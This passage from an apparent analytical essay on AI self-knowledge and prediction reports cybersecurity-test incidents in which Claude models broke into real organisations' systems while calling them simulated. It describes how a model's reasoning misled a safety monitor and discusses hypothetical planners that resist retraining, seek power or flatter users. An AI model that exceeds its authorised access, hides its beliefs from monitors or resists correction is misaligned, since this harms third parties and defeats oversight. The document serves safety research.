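However, a model with more room to write doesn't always reach a better conclusion. It can use the extra space to justify a mistake, as happened in tests that Anthropic ran in 2026.

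### Knowing where they are

Language models can often recognise an artificial situation when asked about it. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the instructions from an honesty test and asked whether they would expect such instructions in real use. The larger, newer models mostly found them implausible. When asked who would write them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

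A model's belief about which system it is can be easier to change. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity, since telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

In 2026, several Claude models were wrong about where they were, with serious consequences. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

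Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the incidents and said that the models mostly acted under a false belief about whether their environment was real. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The change of mind came mostly from Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, individually and without context, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In 72% it treated the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't raise the question.

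Researchers also copied the record up to many different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after it committed to a harmful plan, but almost never by the time it carried out the plan. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

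Another experiment changed the evidence when the model was about to commit to the harmful plan, then let it continue. When the evidence included signs of a real system, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the plan by the original route, and in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

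Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. The translations can contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

The other three models made different mistakes:

- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica. It read 31% of the evidence from this period as real, compared with 66% for a separate instance. It later recognised a real company and stopped, but did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.
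- Claude Opus 4.7 said that its target was a real company in 89% of answers, and that it had permission to access the company's system in 75%. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had none.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated. It assumed that the systems it reached belonged to the exercise, and always said that it had permission.

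### Three readings of what Mythos 5 believed

| Reading | What the model believed | Which assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The systems were simulated | No axiom of KD45; negative introspection for knowledge, if the model thought it *knew* this |
| Knowledge not brought to bear | Facts that imply that the systems were real, but not the conclusion | Closure |
| Stated belief differs from the belief guiding action | The systems were real | Positive introspection if the model was sincere; no axiom if it wasn't |

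The false-belief reading explains why a plain statement stopped the harmful plan. The internal model behaved similarly. It backed off in every replay where researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real, and in none where the sentence said that the target was simulated. This reading has trouble explaining why weaker signs changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. Mythos 5 may have thought that the target was still very unlikely to be real, in which case continuing could be reckless without being illogical. In one exchange it put the chance at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when challenged.

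On the second reading, the model had the information it needed but failed to combine it. The 79% seems to support this, but it isn't quite comparable with the 1%. The separate instances were answering a direct question, whereas the 1% counts only remarks that Mythos 5 volunteered. The separate instances also hadn't seen the instructions describing a simulation, which might lead even a perfect reasoner to interpret the same output differently. The internal model's 31% against 66% is a better comparison in one respect, because that model was considering the question at the time.

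There is also a difference between ignoring a logical consequence and misjudging evidence. A genuine security certificate makes it likely that a system is real, but doesn't logically imply it. A model that gives the certificate too little weight fails to conditionalize properly, but it doesn't violate closure. Opus 4.7 may be a clearer example of a closure failure. It seems to have known enough to infer that it had no permission, and one question was enough to bring out the conclusion. (It may also just have been agreeing with a leading question.)

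Mythos 5's greater candour in private notes and the signals in its activations both favour the third reading. If the model sincerely said that the system was simulated while acting on the belief that it was real, it had a belief that it didn't believe it had. If it was concealing what it believed, its beliefs could satisfy every axiom, since logics of belief don't require honesty. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. If the model had already been acting on the belief that the system was real, it is hard to see why saying so plainly would have stopped it.

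Some of the behaviour may not have depended on any belief about the environment. In replays where the last thing Mythos 5 had read was a reminder of which systems the task covered, it stopped at once 90% of the time. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue whatever it had been doing, and that this tendency also affected how it interpreted new evidence.

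Tests of newer models can't easily settle the matter. In a simulated version of the task, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that was true, the tests don't show what the two models would do if they said the same of a real system.

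### Why it is hard to say what a model believes

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance and note that we can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. An animal that approaches food is probably hungry, so we can infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. But we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. When Mythos 5 carried on despite signs that the system was real, it may have doubted the signs, or believed them and cared more about finishing the task.

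Smith and colleagues add that a model's beliefs depend heavily on context. A prompt can change what a model believes or lead it to play a role, and the two can look the same from outside. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model which expresses a belief in one conversation holds it in another. This applies to Anthropic's separate instances, which had the same weights as the model in the incident but a different context. They show that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, but not that it did so during the incident.

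In ordinary conversation a model does little except produce text, so researchers can't easily check whether its actions contradict its words. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents, which also take actions. The incidents involved agents with long records of what they did, but Anthropic's researchers still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The replays with altered evidence matter most if a belief is a disposition to behave in certain ways, while the activations matter more if it is an internal representation. The evidence from activations is the weakest.

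Developers already use AI monitors that read what a model writes and look for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

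## What weaker assumptions gain and lose in prediction

Current language models have much less self-knowledge than standard epistemic logic assumes. An analyst can respond by assuming less about future planners. The analyst can then make fewer predictions, but those predictions apply to more systems.

### What happens when an analyst drops an assumption

Let A be a set of assumptions about a planner, such as closure together with a goal that extends past Friday. Let M(A) be the set of all possible planners that satisfy A, and let Beh(A) be everything that at least one of them might do in a given situation. Suppose the analyst drops one assumption and is left with A′. Every planner that satisfied A still satisfies A′, and others may join them. Writing ⊆ for "is contained in",

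M(A) ⊆ M(A′), and therefore Beh(A) ⊆ Beh(A′).

The weaker assumptions, A′, can't rule out anything that the stronger assumptions, A, allow. Any prediction that follows from A′ therefore also follows from A, but some predictions that follow from A may not follow from A′. In return, the real system is more likely to satisfy A′ than A. If the real system satisfies a set of assumptions with probability r, any prediction that follows from them is right with probability at least r.

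With closure and suitable assumptions about the planner's goal, we can predict that the greenhouse planner will lock the watering schedule on Thursday. Without closure, we can predict only that it will either lock the schedule or water as usual.

Dropping an assumption sometimes loses nothing. Ding and colleagues proved that, for a large class of arguments about belief, the conclusions are the same with or without the introspection axioms.

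Replacing an assumption is different from weakening it. "The planner draws every conclusion within three steps" is weaker than closure, because closure implies it. "The planner draws conclusions within three steps and no others" contradicts closure and can rule out just as much. An analyst needs evidence for such a replacement, but the new assumption can make predictions more precise and more accurate.

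### Cherniak's dilemma

How many assumptions about an agent can an analyst drop before its beliefs no longer help predict what it will do? *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) starts from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs to rescue the photograph, as Holmes had predicted from what the opponent believed and wanted.

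Philosophers often assumed that we can predict an agent's actions from its beliefs and desires only if it is ideally rational, meaning that it does everything that seems appropriate given those beliefs and desires. Cherniak objects that no finite agent can meet this condition, even with the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe. An agent that met it would find much of mathematics trivial. Sherlock Holmes couldn't have used the condition to predict an opponent who was at all forgetful.

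On a theory at the other extreme, an agent believes whatever it would say yes to, even if it doesn't reason or act accordingly. Someone below a dam could then believe that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, yet never conclude that the dam will break, and stay there. An analyst who knew all of this agent's beliefs would have no reason to expect one action rather than another.

Cherniak concludes that we must be using something in between. An agent with beliefs does some, but not necessarily all, of what seems appropriate, and makes some of the useful inferences. It must also avoid enough inappropriate actions, because otherwise a creature that moved at random would eventually qualify as having any beliefs we chose to attribute to it.

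Daniel Dennett had already asked what could guide the choice of a standard of rationality below perfection. Cherniak's answer is the psychology of the particular agent. We have enough experience of people to know roughly which inferences they find hard, and that they combine two beliefs more reliably when they have both in mind at once. For an unfamiliar AI planner, assuming that it makes "some but not all" inferences predicts very little until someone has measured which ones it makes.

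Stephen Stich raised a related objection to Dennett in 1981. We often ascribe beliefs to people who reason badly, and we can predict some of their mistakes, which a method that assumes rationality seems unable to do. Stich suggested that we understand other people by how much they resemble us. Dennett replied that he had never meant rationality to include perfect consistency or believing everything that one's beliefs imply, and that when someone makes a mistake there may be no fact about precisely what they believed.

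AI analysts have reason to side with Stich about mistakes, because they often need to predict them. His alternative is less useful to them, because a planner trained in an unfamiliar way may not err as people do. Cherniak quotes an earlier remark by Dennett that to predict what believers actually do, we must stop talking about belief and look at their design or physical makeup. This is rarely practical with people, but it is at least sometimes possible with AI systems, because researchers can inspect and alter the network.

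Economists have defended perfect rationality by comparing it to the ideal gas laws, which are false of every real gas but close enough to be useful. Cherniak thinks a better comparison is often phlogiston, the substance chemists once wrongly believed was released in burning. *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (Hooker, 1994) distinguishes idealisations that only simplify a quantity, and so can be reversed, from degenerate ones that can't. By that test, assuming unlimited reasoning is sometimes harmless, as when each further step changes the answer by less and less. The assumption is worse when the prediction depends on timing, as it does in the greenhouse.

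### A case where assuming less predicts better

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to p times the average won 20 Deutschmarks, where p was 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3 depending on the group.

If p = 2/3, no guess above 66.7 makes sense, because the average can't exceed 100. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and then none above 29.6. Players who reason without limit, and expect the same of everyone else, all choose 0.

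Nagel's alternative starts from 50, the average of random guesses. A player who reasons one step chooses 50p, a player who expects others to do that chooses 50p², and so on.

| p | Unlimited reasoning | One step | Two steps | Average first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 27.05 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 36.73 |
| 4/3 | All 0 or all 100 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 60.12 |

Nobody chose 0 when p was 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Almost half of the guesses in these games were close to the numbers predicted by one or two steps of reasoning, and few fell between those numbers. For all three values of p, guesses clustered around the predicted numbers more than chance would explain.

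Allowing any number of steps is the weaker assumption, and it predicts only that guesses will fall near 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on. The more precise prediction, that people take one or two steps, comes from measuring how many steps they take.

A perfect reasoner who expected perfect reasoning from everyone else would have guessed badly. With p = 1/2, the best guess was about 13.5, half of the actual average. However, the unlimited model did better over the four rounds as guesses moved towards 0. The most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps, but players were reasoning from the previous round's average, which kept falling.

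Older language models guessed higher than people, but newer ones mostly guess lower. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the older models GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 guessed 50 when p was 2/3. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* also found that models reasoned less deeply than people, using zero to one step. In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), five newer models played against descriptions of the original human groups and mostly guessed lower than people had. Their average guesses for p = 2/3 ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, according to PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*.

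A lower guess wasn't always better. For p = 1/2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72, close to the best reply to Nagel's players, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00, much too low. The models also failed to identify that 0 can never lose in a two-player game, where the target is always closer to the lower number. So their low guesses are weak evidence that they had reasoned the game through to the end.

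*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested the older Qwen 2.5 models and found that each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. The largest model guessed 44.44 almost every time. No single setting reproduced the spread of human guesses, which suggests that an analyst can't treat many copies of one model as a varied population.

Models may also have read about this famous game in training. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses one new game and three altered ones, in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. The paper tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, at up to ten steps of reasoning. When told how deeply an opponent reasoned, the models found the right move 41% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and game,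 and were within one step at least 80% of the time. Their individual steps were usually correct, and their errors came from taking too many or too few.

When the models had to work out the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, accuracy stayed above 80% in one game and fell below 3% in another, so an analyst can't measure a model's depth once and use that figure everywhere. The games test beliefs about other players, so the results also don't measure how many steps a model would take when reasoning about its own retraining.

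### A case where assuming less is costly

In some games, no amount of watching reveals how deeply a player reasons. Zhang and Sarkar describe two players who each claim part of a pool of items. If a player who doesn't reason claims some bundle, a one-step reasoner claims everything else. A two-step reasoner expects that and claims the original bundle, so someone who sees only the claims can't tell a two-step reasoner from a player who doesn't reason at all.

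*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. In its setup, an observer already knows an agent's policy π, which is what the agent would do in every situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a rule p, which turns wants into actions and includes the agent's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

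Any reward function fits some rule, because p can be "do π, whatever you want". Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out a single goal.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any fitting pair has to contain enough information to produce π, and these absurd ones need hardly any more:

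- The agent wants nothing and does π anyway.
- It wants only to do π at each moment, and always takes the most rewarding action.
- It wants only to avoid doing π at each moment, and always takes the least rewarding action.

Every sensible pair also has a reversed version that is about as simple. A greenhouse planner that wants a large harvest and pursues it well behaves just like one that wants a small harvest and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a human is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias.

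Strong assumptions about self-knowledge avoid some of this ambiguity. Suppose an analyst knows that the greenhouse planner foresees its retraining, understands the effects and takes them into account. If the planner leaves the schedule unlocked, it probably has no goal that the lock would serve. Without those assumptions, the planner may still want the harvest but have failed to foresee the retraining, understand its effects or take them into account.

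All the fitting pairs imply the same behavior from the present planner, so an observer who knew its whole policy could predict it without choosing between them. The choice matters when the planner changes, for example when the operators install a faster processor. A planner that wanted the harvest but reasoned too slowly to lock the schedule may now lock it, whereas one that never minded being retrained won't.

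The operators could try to tell these two apart by explaining on Tuesday that the retraining will remove the planner's goal, and seeing what it does. This test assumes that the explanation changes the planner's beliefs but not its goal. The theorem doesn't supply that assumption, though it seems much weaker than closure. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, which they call normative, would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

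Their theorem is about behaviour, and researchers can also look inside an AI system. But to identify an internal pattern as the system's goal, they still need a view about what goals do.

### A case where assuming less costs little

Predictions about power-seeking hold even for agents that make surprisingly bad decisions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an earlier theorem about agents that can observe their whole environment. For most reward functions, such an agent has an optimal policy under which it stays alive and keeps its options open. Real agents can't observe everything and don't choose optimally, so Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli looked for a weaker condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

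"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" calls an agent retargetable if changing its goal, or some other setting, can redirect its choices. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so changing the 1 to any other number redirects the agent from A to B. The paper shows that for most settings, a retargetable agent ends up in the larger set of outcomes. Staying on usually leads to more possible outcomes than shutting down, since an agent that is off can't do anything.

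Suppose a greenhouse planner can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and grow tomatoes, cucumbers or lettuce. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, and each is a possible goal.

| How the planner chooses | Share of cases in which it stays on |
|---|---|
| It takes the outcome it values most | 18 of 24 |
| It takes the outcome it values least | 18 of 24 |
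| It picks an outcome at random | 3/4 on average |
| It always shuts down | 0 of 24 |

The planner that gets everything backwards stays on as often as the perfect one. Only the last planner, which Turner and Tadepalli would call stubborn, lacks this tendency, because changing its goal can't redirect it.

The result shows that the tendency doesn't require optimal choice. But the shares depend on counting every goal equally, and training doesn't pick goals that way, so they don't give the chance that a particular trained system will seek power.

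A planner's lack of self-knowledge can weaken the prediction more than poor choices do. A greenhouse planner that hasn't realised it will lose its goal treats the lock the same way the stubborn planner does, whichever crop it wants to grow.

### Assume the most

One policy is to assume that a planner knows everything, including everything about itself. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks whether an AI would cause a catastrophe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If so, the designers should treat this as a bug, even if they are confident that the AI will never have such powers. The page compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets aligned. Engineers would fix the program, however rare the alignment.

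Operators who kept the greenhouse planner harmless by hiding the maintenance calendar would fail this test, because they rely on the planner never learning the date. Arbital allows precautions based on what a planner probably can't do, but only as a backup. When an AI gains a new ability, it should also pause until people have approved the use of that ability.

In the comments, a reader asked whether a system of many parts must stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He thought this would be nice but ambitious, and he considered large gaps between the parts unlikely. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit it or shut down.

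The test is useful for judging designs because it doesn't depend on estimates of what a planner will work out. It isn't meant to forecast what a planner will do, and it doesn't establish that a planner is safe when it knows less. Arbital's standard is safety *even if* the AI knows everything, but an analyst could easily consider only the best-informed planner, assuming it must be the most dangerous.

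### When ignorance does the harm

Some planners do damage because they are wrong about themselves or their situation. The Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests often treated those systems as simulated or assumed they had permission. An analyst who assumed the models understood their situation would have been too optimistic. A planner that ignores how self-modification will affect its later choices can damage itself by accident. In the off-switch game, a planner that is wrongly confident about what people want will refuse to defer to them.

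*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that flattery, fabrication and deception by language models can all be rational responses to a wrong model of the world. In its simplest example, an assistant can either flatter a user or answer honestly. Flattery wins approval with probability s and honesty with probability h. The assistant wrongly assumes that s + h = 1.

Suppose flattery gets 60% approval (s = 0.6) and honesty gets 80% (h = 0.8). An assistant that predicted both rates accurately would be honest. But an assistant that has only ever flattered people sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get 40%, and keeps flattering. An assistant that has always been honest sees 80% approval, expects only 20% from flattery, and stays honest, so either habit can last.

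Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting outcome for the mistaken assistant when h is above 0.5 and s is below 0.5. For an accurate assistant, h only has to be greater than s. If both are below 0.5, the mistaken assistant keeps switching, because whichever option it is following makes the other look better.

The reasoning is correct, but the threshold of 0.5 comes from the assumption that the probabilities add up to 1. If the assistant assumed that they added up to 1.4, the threshold would be 0.7. After seeing 60% approval for flattery it would expect 80% for honesty, and it would switch. The trap also depends on how seldom the assistant tries honesty. In the original example, its estimate for flattery is

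0.6f + 0.2(1 − f),

where f is the share of the time that it flatters. This exceeds 0.5 only if f is above 0.75, so an assistant that was honest more than a quarter of the time would come to prefer honesty.

Xu and colleagues describe safety as a discrete phase that depends on the agent's prior beliefs instead of varying continuously with reward. In this example, safety depends on both beliefs and reward, since changing s or h can change the outcome. An assistant with an accurate model also switches abruptly, at the point where h overtakes s, because it has only two actions. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models supported their predictions. Those results are evidence that something like this happens, but many other wrong models could also make flattery last.

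An accurate model isn't always safer. If flattery gets 80% approval and honesty 60%, an accurate assistant always flatters, while a mistaken one that starts out honest stays honest. The mistaken assistant hasn't noticed that its evidence comes only from its own habit and that it has no direct evidence about the alternative. If it noticed this and tried both, it would become honest in the original example and a flatterer in this one. More self-knowledge makes it better at getting approval, so whether it becomes safer depends on what people approve of.

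### Assume what researchers have measured

A second policy is to assume that a planner has the self-knowledge that tests have found in similar systems. Of the three policies, this one works best for forecasting a system much like those tested. In Nagel's results, for example, a measured depth of one or two steps of reasoning predicted people's first guesses far better than unlimited reasoning did.

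Measurements of AI systems go out of date quickly, however. An analyst who relied on the guess of 50 from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 would have badly misjudged the models of 2025. The way a test presents information also affects the results. The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested did well in one game and almost always failed in another. A low score can also mean only that the question didn't prompt the model to use knowledge it had.

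For safety, the average may be the wrong figure to use. Suppose that planners like the greenhouse one draw the conclusion about Friday in 30% of tests. That is a reasonable forecast for one planner on one Thursday. But if the operators run twenty such planners, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one draws the conclusion is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or more than 99.9%. Copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance could be much lower, but an upgrade could also sharply raise the 30% rate for all of them at once.

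### Check a range of assumptions

A third policy is to vary the assumptions and see which conclusions still hold. The greenhouse planner may or may not work out by Thursday that it will lose its goal, and it may value the future in any of the three ways that Everitt and colleagues distinguished, which makes six cases. It locks the schedule in only one of them. The prediction that it will do so is therefore fragile, though its probability isn't necessarily one in six, because the cases may not be equally likely.

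The range of planners has to exclude something. If it includes every possible combination of goals and reasoning, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies and the analyst can't conclude anything about the planner's goal. If it includes planners that never act on their beliefs, the analyst can't conclude anything about their behaviour either, which is Cherniak's objection to belief without rationality. Measurements can help an analyst decide what to exclude, but Arbital's test is a reason to keep the best-informed planner even if no existing system is close to it, and the flattery example is a reason to include mistaken planners too.

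An analyst who doesn't know which of the six cases is real may be unable to predict whether the planner will lock the schedule, but can still predict the direction of any effect from telling it about its retraining. In all six cases, telling the planner either makes locking more likely or makes no difference.

Operators can use the same check to compare precautions. Hiding the calendar works only if the planner can't find out about Friday another way. In all six cases, disabling the lock before Monday prevents the planner from using it. This would also stop a planner that tried to use the lock because of a false belief. A planner that wants to protect its goal might still look for another way, and the operators would have to check each alternative separately.
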